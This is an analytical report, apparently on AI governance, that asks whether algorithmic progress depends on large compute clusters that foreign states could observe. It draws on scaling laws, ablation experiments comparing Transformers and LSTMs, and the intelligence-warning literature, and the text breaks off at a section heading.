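# Whether algorithmic progress in AI depends on compute and so stays visible to compute monitoring

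## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Developers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Governments are particularly interested in compute because it consists of physical chips and buildings. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and compute governance researchers study how states could track and regulate the hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is better suited to this than the other inputs, because data and algorithms are intangible and anyone with a copy can share them at almost no cost. Compute monitoring means tracking who holds AI chips and data centers, how large these installations are and, where possible, what their owners use them for.

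An algorithm, here a method for designing or training an AI model, is an idea. Inventing one requires no factory or test site, so a rival state that found a much better one might gain a sudden lead before anyone abroad noticed. In a 2023 passage that Sastry and colleagues quote, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison wrote that nuclear weapons are objects an inspector can count, whereas "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual". *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company OpenAI, raises a related concern about scientific discoveries that an AI system makes for its owner. It suggests that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see such work from outside a small data center.

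Some analysts reply that important algorithms are less private than this. They argue that a better method helps only with large amounts of compute, and that researchers find it only by running many costly experiments, so the work happens at computing facilities that outsiders can watch. This reply combines a claim about how AI progress works with a claim about what a foreign observer can learn in time, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

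### Measuring compute and progress

Engineers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. They measure a job by its total FLOP and the hardware by its FLOP per second. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Ten of them running at full speed for a day perform about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, and one would take ten days to perform the same total. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, separates the two measures because research can need one without the other. A technique for splitting a job among thousands of chips may take few operations to test, but nobody can test it at scale without thousands of chips. The hardware matters more than the total to an outside observer, because a developer willing to wait longer can perform the same number of operations on fewer chips.

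A cluster is a group of AI chips, in one or more data centers, that can work together on one job. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Experiment compute is what a developer spends on trying out and validating methods, not on training the final model or serving users. If a laboratory trains 200 trial models at 1 unit of compute each and then a final model at 100 units, the final model's training compute is 100 units and the experiment compute is 200. Someone who knew only the size of the final run would miss two thirds of the total compute.

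Training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model for tasks. They include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process reinforces the attempts that succeed. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used in training. Under such a law, the error falls smoothly as compute grows, but each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before.

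Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" because better data may account for much of the improvement. This data includes the output of other models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, so it reaches a given capability with less compute.

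Researchers usually measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to match the old method. If the old method needs 3 units of compute to perform as well as the new one does with 1, the gain is 3. Because the gain may vary with compute, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The gain is about the same at every C for a scale-independent innovation, but changes with C for a scale-dependent one. In the cases that matter here, it grows as C increases. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an invented example of a method with a gain of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

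### The four steps

With these terms, the argument that a large foreign advance would not stay hidden runs as follows.

1. Realization premise: large algorithmic gains appear only when developers use the method with large compute.
2. Discovery premise: finding and validating new methods takes heavy experiment compute.
3. Visibility premise: the compute in question stands on clusters that an outside state can observe.
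4. Warning step: by seeing the compute, the outside state learns in time that a breakthrough has happened.

An example shows what the realization premise adds to the argument. Suppose the leading state trains its best model with 100 units of compute and a rival has 1 unit. If the rival finds a method that makes compute 100 times as effective even at the rival's small scale, it can match the leading state with the hardware it already owns. Now suppose instead that 1 unit with the new method matches only 5 units with the old one, while 10 units match 100. To match the leading state, the rival then needs ten times the hardware, or must run its present hardware ten times as long.

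If the realization premise is false, the most capable systems need not come from the largest clusters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a treaty limit on training compute works only as long as advanced models need large, monitored clusters. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. Monitoring meant only to give warning would also fail, because the training would not need a cluster large enough for monitors to notice. Sastry and colleagues offer some reassurance. They argue that cheaper training lets more actors reach any fixed level of capability, but that the few with the most compute stay ahead while more compute still improves capability. That holds if the leaders also have the new method, which they would not if another developer kept it secret.

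The discovery premise can fail on its own. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a method need not be discovered at the scale where it shows its main benefit, and that researchers may often identify compute-hungry methods in small experiments. A small team could then find the idea without attracting attention, and the first large trace would be the run that exploits it. The outside state could still detect that run, but it would have lost the months or years of research in which it might have noticed earlier. The reverse can also happen. If discovery takes heavy experiment compute and the finished method runs on modest hardware, all the visible activity comes before the breakthrough, and an observer who waits for a giant training run will wait too long. Either premise is therefore enough to give the state a chance to notice an advance, but how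 much warning it gets depends on which one holds.

If the visibility premise fails, the compute exists but the observer misses it. A state might put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. It might rent chips through the cloud, so that observers could see the data center but not who was using it. Or it might spread one training run over many small sites, which Barnett treats as a main way around compute limits.

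### What counts as warning

The warning step borrows its term from intelligence work. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little consensus among American agencies on how to define warning. In the older military sense, warning is a judgment that an attack is imminent. An early CIA text, *Strategic Warning*, describes this sense as a long-standing influence on US thinking. A later CIA paper, also called *Strategic Warning*, defines warning more broadly as "timely analytic perception and effective communication to policy officials", and distinguishes it from tactical warning of particular incidents. Small Wars Journal, summarising a 2003 CIA essay, explains that strategic warning concerns long-term developments and gives officials time to move resources and make plans. By that definition, Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise, because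 Washington had long known of Japan's designs on the Pacific.

The CIA paper places the question of when and how an adversary will "make a weapons breakthrough" under tactical warning. In the CIA's sense, learning that a rival is amassing chips is strategic warning, while learning that its researchers have found a new method is closer to tactical warning and harder to do. The argument about compute requires a combination of the two: notice of a specific development, early enough for a government to act on it. From here on, this report uses "strategic warning" to mean that combination.

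All three premises can be true while the warning step is false. A state might have several very large clusters, all visible on commercial satellite images and busy all year. Its researchers could use a third of the capacity for experiments, find a method that works only at great scale, and train a model with it on the machines they already have. Finding the method and training the model would both take heavy compute, and all of that compute would be in view. But outside observers would see no change from the year before, because the state would have put up no new buildings and its power draw would have stayed the same.

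An observation should raise an analyst's estimate that a breakthrough has happened only if the observation is more likely with a breakthrough than without one. If the estimate is 5 percent, an image of a rival's clusters should leave it at 5 percent, because the clusters would be there in either case. But if major advances require a lot of compute, and the analyst would have seen it, then the absence of any large cluster in a state pushes the estimate close to zero. Sastry and colleagues similarly note that cloud companies' records of how much compute a customer used can rule out some systems. The three premises thus give good grounds for reassurance about countries with little compute. They give much weaker grounds for expecting a warning about a country with plenty of compute, which is the kind of country a government would worry about.

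An analyst would learn more from a sudden building programme, but it might have several explanations. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is in fact preparing a national cloud service. Military analysts call this ambiguous warning, which a discussion of the US Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* defines as knowing that something is coming without knowing quite what or when, as when troops mobilise and their destination is unclear. A correct reading must still reach the officials who can decide, and *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes many steps between collection and those officials, with errors possible at several of them.

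The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of two strong models in December 2024 and January 2025 may be a real example of public signs failing to produce a warning. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says that press profiles and private analysts had pointed to the company well before the releases, yet senior officials in two administrations said they were surprised. The episode is only suggestive, because it remains unclear what the intelligence agencies knew in secret.

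### Who holds which part

No published work appears to set out all four steps together for intelligence services to use. The argument combines ideas from research on compute governance and algorithmic progress, most of which was written for other purposes.

The realization premise has support in national-security circles and in industry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, writes that the current path to breakthrough AI relies on amassing vast compute in massive data centers. Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese laboratories, says that those laboratories have world-class talent but that a shortage of compute holds them back. It also accuses them of staying close to American laboratories by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of the American ones. If that is right, distillation is an exception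 to the discovery premise, because an imitator can skip many of the experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues come closest to linking the discovery of algorithmic gains to their realization. Their experiments and extrapolations attribute most of the measured gains to scale-dependent methods. They argue that limits on compute would make gains harder for developers to find as well as to realize, since a method that transforms large models may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that bigger experiments make it easier to tell such a method from a well-tuned older one. Both works are about how fast AI would progress if compute stopped growing, not about espionage.

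Barnett accepts that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate their ideas, but doubts that they need enough compute for caps alone to slow progress dramatically. Sanderson and colleagues also conclude that controlling hardware is insufficient, because some useful methods work at any scale. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness on security at AI companies, makes the bolder prediction that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs will matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. This prediction is compatible with the realization premise, although people sometimes read it as denying that compute matters. A hundredfold algorithmic gain may itself depend on a large cluster, in which case the prediction mainly implies that failing to detect such a cluster would do more harm.

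Sastry and colleagues are the main source on visibility. They propose that governments estimate other states' AI capabilities from public information and satellite images of data centers, but concede that an image of a data center does not identify the models inside. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, likewise calls data centers and their power sources visible physical infrastructure, but it concerns verifying agreed limits, where a treaty could compel the owner to hand over logs. Much of the compute governance literature assumes this sort of cooperation, with reporting duties, chip registries or inspectors, none of which is available to an intelligence service watching an unwilling rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does consider concealment, and lists power-grid analysis, human sources and intercepted communications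 as ways to find secret sites.

Two works come close to addressing whether intelligence agencies could track AI progress by monitoring compute. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single project to build AI with broadly human abilities, proposes an intelligence division to follow Chinese progress through the energy use of data centers, the effect of export controls, and lists of key organisations and researchers. Compute is one of several indicators in the plan, which warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before. By contrast, a commentary in AI Frontiers calls chips and data centers potentially unreliable proxies for progress. It says spy agencies could miss a powerful new model design, and that progress may come faster than anyone can observe and interpret it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how much risk secret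 AI projects pose and how to detect them among its open research questions.

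## Theory: how the gain from an algorithm can grow with compute

Whether the realization premise holds depends on how a method's compute-equivalent gain changes as developers train larger models. Researchers can calculate this change from scaling laws. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) fit a separate curve to each method and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same error. The same calculation works for any two methods whose errors follow power laws.

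### From two error curves to a gain

Part of a model's error remains however much compute goes into training, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible. Suppose the reducible error is aC^(−α) when developers train with the old method on compute C, and bC^(−β) when they use the new one. The exponents α and β determine how fast the error falls as compute grows, while the coefficients a and b determine how high each curve sits. If C′ is the compute at which the new method reaches the old method's error, then

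b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α), so C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β).

Dividing the old method's compute by the new method's gives the gain:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with compute if the new curve is steeper (β greater than α) and shrinks if it is shallower, in which case the method may eventually make models worse. Forethought, for example, cites research suggesting that data filtering improves models trained with little compute but not those trained with a lot.

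If α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the exponent of C is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.5. Going from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP multiplies it by 10.

Now suppose the two curves cross at 10^18 FLOP, where the gain is 1. To match an old-method run of 10^15 FLOP, the new method needs about three times as much compute, and a laboratory that tested it only at that scale would probably drop it. To match an old-method run of 10^24 FLOP, it needs a tenth as much. If a leading state trains at 10^24 FLOP with the old method and a rival trains at 10^22 with the new one, the rival's model matches an old-method run of about 6 × 10^22. To catch up, the rival would have to train at 10^23 FLOP, ten times its present total. If the leader also adopts the new method, its hundredfold lead in compute becomes equivalent to a lead of about 250-fold with both states using the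 old method.

These results are very sensitive to the exponents. With β at 0.07 instead of 0.06, the same millionfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 52. Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar test on their estimate of progress up to 2023. They held the error at 10^16 FLOP fixed and varied the gap between two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. Their central estimate of the total gain was 3,360, but the results ranged from 485 to 35,860. A theory can therefore be right that gains grow with compute and still be of little use for predicting the size of a particular gain.

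A gain can also grow without a simple change of exponent. Developers have to divide their training compute between a larger model and more data. An influential 2020 rule, Kaplan scaling, favoured larger models, and a 2022 rule, Chinchilla scaling, shifted the balance towards data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much worse the older rule performs if the newer one is correct. Under the older rule, data grows so slowly that the error due to limited data comes to dominate. That error falls only as C^(−0.076), while the whole reducible error under the newer rule falls as about C^(−0.154). As compute increases, the gain from switching rules first shrinks and then grows. Anyone can copy the newer rule, which is a short formula, but it helps developers with a lot of compute much more.

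If the old method's performance levels off below the new method's level, no amount of compute will let it reach that level, and the gain there is undefined.

When an algorithm's gain grows with compute, it is also hard to tell how many discoveries lie behind a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that are all Transformers with a mixture of experts. The Transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and a mixture of experts uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The gain of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, an older type of network, but stays at 2 when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The series includes no new inventions, so the growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from using an old invention with more compute. An analyst who finds rapid algorithmic progress in a foreign country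 may therefore be seeing the effect of its growing computing clusters.

### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

Economists have put the same idea into models of AI progress as a whole. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether AI systems could accelerate their own development. Forecasters conventionally treat capability as algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, so that doubling either one has the same effect. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues set this against an extreme case:

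capability = min(algorithm quality, compute) × compute,

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms raise capability only until their quality equals the available compute. Any further improvement does nothing until compute catches up. The following table compares the two models, using arbitrary units.

| Algorithm quality | Compute | Capability, conventional model | Capability, extreme model |
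|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the conventional model, a state with 10 units of compute becomes ten times as capable when it improves its algorithms from 10 to 100. In the extreme model, it gains nothing until it acquires more compute, and then its capability rises a hundredfold. A foreign observer would see the new hardware before the jump in capability, as the realization premise suggests.

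The result is different for a state that already has 100 units of compute and uses algorithms of quality 10. If it improves its algorithms to quality 100, it becomes ten times as capable in both models without adding any chips. Even the model most favourable to the realization premise therefore allows the advance on unchanged clusters described earlier, and evidence that gains grow with scale cannot rule it out.

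Cunningham and colleagues regard the experiments by Gundlach's group as conclusive evidence against the conventional model, but they present the extreme model only as an illustration. The truth may lie anywhere between the two, and standard measurements do little to narrow the range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many tests into one capability score and model it as k · log(compute) + b. Better methods could raise b, which saves the same factor of compute at every scale. They could also raise k, in which case the saving might be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Ho and colleagues assume that only b changes, because they have too few frontier models at widely different scales to test the alternative. Citing their yearly rate of progress against the realization premise would therefore be circular, since the rate is assumed to be the same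 at every scale.

How much a growing gain matters also depends on what a government is worried about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on compute stays constant with developers whose spending grows exponentially. Both groups benefit from cheaper hardware and shared advances in algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, the constant spenders eventually catch up, even when new methods make errors fall more steeply with compute and so favour the largest developers. On some measures without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the developers whose spending grows can stay ahead indefinitely.

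The realization premise is thus more plausible for a lead over other states than for a fixed level of ability. For example, a state with modest clusters may develop a model that can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability later than other states do, but without any visible build-up. Fogelson and colleagues add that catching up may take a long time and requires at least some algorithmic progress to keep spreading between developers.

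### Did growing compute shape the algorithms?

The argument so far has been that progress needs large clusters because some methods happen to work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found these methods because compute was growing quickly and they were looking for ways to make good use of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask why we do not live in a world where everyone knows how to design a superintelligent system but nobody has enough compute to run it efficiently. One answer is that researchers short of compute would have no incentive to look for such a design, and no way to validate it if they found one.

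A hypothetical choice between two methods shows how this could affect the historical record. Suppose a laboratory trains at 10^22 FLOP and can develop only one of them. The first has a gain of 4 at every scale. The second has a gain of 1.5 at 10^22 FLOP, which grows at the rate in the earlier example and reaches about 4.7 at 10^25. The laboratory has good reason to choose the second if it expects to train at 10^25 FLOP within a few years, but would choose the first if it expects to stay at 10^22. After a decade of rapid growth in compute, most known advances might resemble the second method even if methods like the first had been available all along.

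If compute stopped growing, researchers would want the lowest error at the scale they had, and would no longer have a reason to value a steep curve for its own sake. Cunningham and colleagues think researchers might then develop algorithms that made ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors follow incentives, so a shortage of one input leads them to find ways to use less of it. Barnett makes a similar point about his survey of past innovations, which covers a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. He thinks scarcity would probably push research towards methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful for smaller systems.

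This is a serious objection to extrapolating from the past. A country under chip export controls is in the position of the second laboratory. Its researchers have a strong incentive to look for methods that richer competitors passed over, and they can test them at the scale where they intend to use them. Evidence from compute-rich American companies may be a poor guide to what they will find. However, neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Barnett show that large gains at small scale remain to be found, and researchers with little compute have been looking for some time.

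### Pools of undiscovered methods

Forethought's 2026 notes approach the question by considering the supply of undiscovered methods. One possibility is a single pool of improvements that are equally useful at every scale. In that case, more compute lets researchers run more experiments, but making each experiment larger does not help them recognise a good method. A method that would give a gain of 3 today would still give 3 if it were discovered two years later.

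Forethought contrasts this with a series of pools that open as compute grows. Each pool contains methods that become significant only above a certain number of FLOP. When the largest training runs pass that point, a few well-equipped researchers begin to explore the pool, and others join as the necessary compute becomes affordable. In this model, delaying a discovery can increase its immediate gain. A method that would give a gain of 3 today might give 100 later, because developers would immediately use it in much larger runs.

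Someone who accepts this second picture might expect slower progress at fixed compute than they did before. Using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach's group, Forethought calculates that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled only about every 13 months. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers. If the future resembles the past, a freeze on compute would slow algorithmic progress a great deal.

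But the same picture gives less reason to think the future will resemble the past, because the historical record covers only the pools that have already opened. A pool that opens on the way to 10^32 FLOP might contain many more useful methods than were available at 10^27, and researchers could keep drawing on it after compute had stopped growing. Forethought thinks larger scales likely offer a greater variety of improvements, just as there is probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten. This comparison makes the idea plausible but is weak evidence about neural networks. If the idea is right, a state that had just finished a very large cluster could go on making discoveries for years without building anything more.

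Forethought argues that larger experiments make it easier to tell scale-dependent methods from well-tuned older ones. Suppose, for example, that a clumsy first implementation wastes two thirds of the compute. A method with a true gain of 1.5 at 10^18 FLOP would then appear to have a gain of 0.5, and researchers might well abandon it. If the true gain grew to 15 at 10^24 FLOP, this implementation would still show a gain of 5. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. A bad implementation might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, which would still be too large a gain to overlook.

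This supports the discovery premise only in part. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an objection similar to that of Sanderson and colleagues, that small experiments and careful scaling analysis might be enough. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the gain roughly triples between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP. Someone who measured both curves over that range could predict the gain at 10^24 FLOP using no more than a millionth of that compute on any one run. But the gain is sensitive to the exponents, as described earlier, so a small error in either slope becomes a large error in the prediction. Large experiments reduce the need for judgement and luck, but that doesn't make them indispensable.

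The pool picture also matters for policy. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so after five years a run at the cap would match one 243 times larger today. This is a reason to restrict algorithm research too, a step the proposal itself calls controversial. If much of the threefold decline depended on growing compute, the cap alone would limit capabilities for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

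The opposite policy, which lets compute grow while slowing progress in algorithms, would work less well. Forethought describes one such plan, *AI 2040*, which would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Each increase in compute would open new pools of methods and make those methods more obvious, so researchers would find it hard not to discover them.

By the same reasoning, a method that works only at large scale may be hard to keep secret. If a foreign laboratory finds one through very large experiments, companies in a leading state that run experiments of the same size have a fair chance of finding it independently. That state's government would then know that the method exists and roughly how much it helps, but not whether the foreign laboratory had it, or since when.

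### Can a new method make the curve steeper?

The power-law version of the realization premise requires new methods to change the exponent, and theorists disagree about whether they can. According to Chen and colleagues, the conventional wisdom is that architectural changes generally affect only the coefficient. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) outlines two explanations for the exponents. The mainstream view traces them to power-law patterns in the training data. A newer view attributes them to general mechanisms, such as the use of softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. On the newer view, varying the details of the architecture or the data changes the coefficients but not the exponents.

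If that hypothesis is right, it counts against the realization premise, because a method that changes only the coefficient has the same gain at every scale, and that gain may be very large. With an exponent of 0.05, a method that cut the reducible error by a fifth at every scale would have a gain of (1/0.8)^20, or about 87. A state could get the full gain on a small cluster.

Some evidence points the other way, though most of it is limited. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. In a simplified mathematical model, this raised the exponent relating error to model size from about 0.12 to 0.31. They leave open whether the result carries over to large language models, where recent evidence suggests that the advantage may fade with scale. Chen and colleagues found that,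 in actual language models, adding depth to a network during training made its error curve steeper. The gain was 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP, and they project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 for a large test model. A gain that grows with compute contradicts the conventional wisdom, but growth this slow would hardly change the ranking of states.

No rigorous theory can settle the matter yet. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports that no mathematical analysis of scaling laws covers the Transformer, and it lists predicting how exponents and constants vary with the choice of algorithm as an important gap. The power-law derivation shows that the realization premise is coherent, because a method can be useless in a small run and decisive in a large one. Only experiments can show whether the important methods have behaved this way. Even if they all have, a curve fitted to known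 methods does not limit the coefficient of a method nobody has invented, so a new method could still help at small scale.

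## Training experiments on whether gains grow with scale

Researchers can test whether a method's gain grows with compute by training models of several sizes with and without the method and comparing the error curves. This is laborious because a fair comparison requires tuning each method separately at every size. Gundlach and colleagues made the broadest attempt, to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed several figures when they revised their paper in November 2026, but commentators still quote the first version.

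### Removing one improvement at a time

They began with a Transformer that had 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and used design choices that are common today. Then they put older choices back one at a time, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Loss is a measure of error that falls as a model assigns more probability to the text that actually comes next. The researchers compared the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

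Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order, gave a 1.44-fold gain. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave a 1.87-fold gain, and replacing SGD, an older optimizer, with AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a step the optimizer takes at each stage of training, made less than 5 percent difference.

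The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the individual gains. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older choices back at once, they measured a 1.33-fold gain for the modern design, while multiplying the individual gains predicted 3.55-fold. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, they measured 7.9-fold, while multiplication predicted 21.7-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so judging engines by such swaps would exaggerate how much they had improved.

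The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. In the individual runs, the four newer choices come fairly close to their predicted gain.

Published estimates for methods the team did not test add less than another factor of ten, so all the known improvements together give a gain of less than 100 at small scale. Either the figure of 22,000 is far too high, or most of that gain came from something that small ablations miss.

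### Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes

The gains may be larger in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same text: modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers with the four older choices restored, and LSTMs. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each family, the team tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and fitted a rule for choosing the rate. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

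After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to each family. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula derived earlier, the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^(1−0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. The modern Transformer's gain over the retro one grows by only about 10 percent for each tenfold increase. Switching optimizers also made little difference to the slope. These results suggest that the Transformer's gain depended strongly on scale, while the gains from later refinements hardly did.

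The Transformer was also clearly better than the LSTM at the smallest sizes. It reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 nominally performs in one second, and the LSTM needed roughly eight times as much. The Transformer is the most important scale-dependent method on record, and in these experiments its advantage was already visible in small tests, though in theory a method could look useless in small tests and be decisive in large ones.

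The second scale-dependent change is the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling. The team estimated its effect from the calculation described earlier, without training any models. Their equation gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because Kaplan and his colleagues fitted it to small models and left some parameters out of the count. The mistake wasted almost no compute at the scale where they worked, but a great deal at larger scales. Other conclusions drawn from small runs, including the one about LSTMs, could fail at larger scales too.

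### Rebuilding the gain up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then combined these results and extrapolated them to the compute that developers were using in 2023, which gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts half as much as a hundredfold one. Together they contribute a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributes about 2.6. That 2.6 matches the 1.33 from modernising the Transformer multiplied by the 2 that the team allows for mixture of experts.

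The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Data selection, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into pieces for the model) and many small innovations could have contributed to the difference. In the first version of the paper, the 2023 total was 6,930, which fell short by a factor of about 3. The revision therefore halved the total and doubled the unexplained factor, but the share due to scale-dependent changes fell only from 89 to 88 percent.

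Commentators more often repeat another number from the first version. Forethought gives the total gain as 21,400, and Epoch AI gives it as more than 20,000. The 21,400 is an extrapolation to the larger training runs of 2025, while the 22,000 stops at 2023, so the two figures don't match even though they are close.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 22,000 figure, also contains evidence against the explanation. Some of its statistical models let the exponents change over time, and the fitted changes were negligible. Those models rely on published results from systems that differ in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing and held the rest fixed. Their experiments are the better test of whether slopes differ, though they were run at far smaller scale.

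### Progress relative to what?

Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm is the baseline, which they call reference dependence. In their example, described earlier, the gain of mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but their gain over ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every piece of text, does not grow at all.

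The 63 percent figure is based on frontier training compute growing about 4.2-fold a year. The zero follows from the team's assumption that mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale. With a third baseline, a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, the growth rate changes with scale.

Even if efficiency keeps rising quickly relative to a fixed old algorithm, it therefore may not improve at all relative to the models that developers use today. A government watching a rival needs to know whether the rival can train better models than its competitors with the same compute. A growth rate measured against LSTMs doesn't measure this, because both states already have the Transformer.

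### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest of these runs used about 10^18 FLOP, but the results are extrapolated to models that used up to about 10^23. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that how much the gains depend on scale might itself change with scale. In the first version of the paper, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP. The revised version adds larger LSTMs, so the two families now cover similar ranges, but the experiments are still far smaller than frontier models.

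Gundlach and colleagues checked how much their total depends on the difference between the two exponents. Varying it by 25 percent while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed gave the range of 485 to 35,860 mentioned earlier. Without fixing the loss at any measured point, the range was 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is harsher than necessary because it also changes the losses they observed. Varying the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the total much less. In all these checks, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

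These ranges are not confidence intervals. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, and a 25 percent change in the difference is more than six times that. Tuning is a more serious source of doubt, especially for the LSTM. When the team turned off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9, a large improvement from changing a single setting. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size, so the number of layers doesn't seem to be the problem. But researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. With equal attention, the LSTM's curve might be steeper.

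The same paper describes a precedent. Researchers long believed that SGD was inherently worse than Adam (AdamW's predecessor) for training Transformers, but later work with better settings found only a small difference.

The reconstruction also combines results from different set-ups. The Transformer's exponent is 0.093 in the team's own runs, but the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla calculation uses a formula with an exponent of 0.154, which other researchers fitted with different data and a different tokenizer. Multiplying the two gains assumes that they hold across set-ups.

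Cunningham and colleagues treat these experiments as conclusive. The experiments come close to establishing that a method's gain can vary with scale, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the gain is at 10^23 FLOP. They also did not test datasets or post-training, so they cannot show how gains from either would change with compute.

### A second test, on two sizes of model

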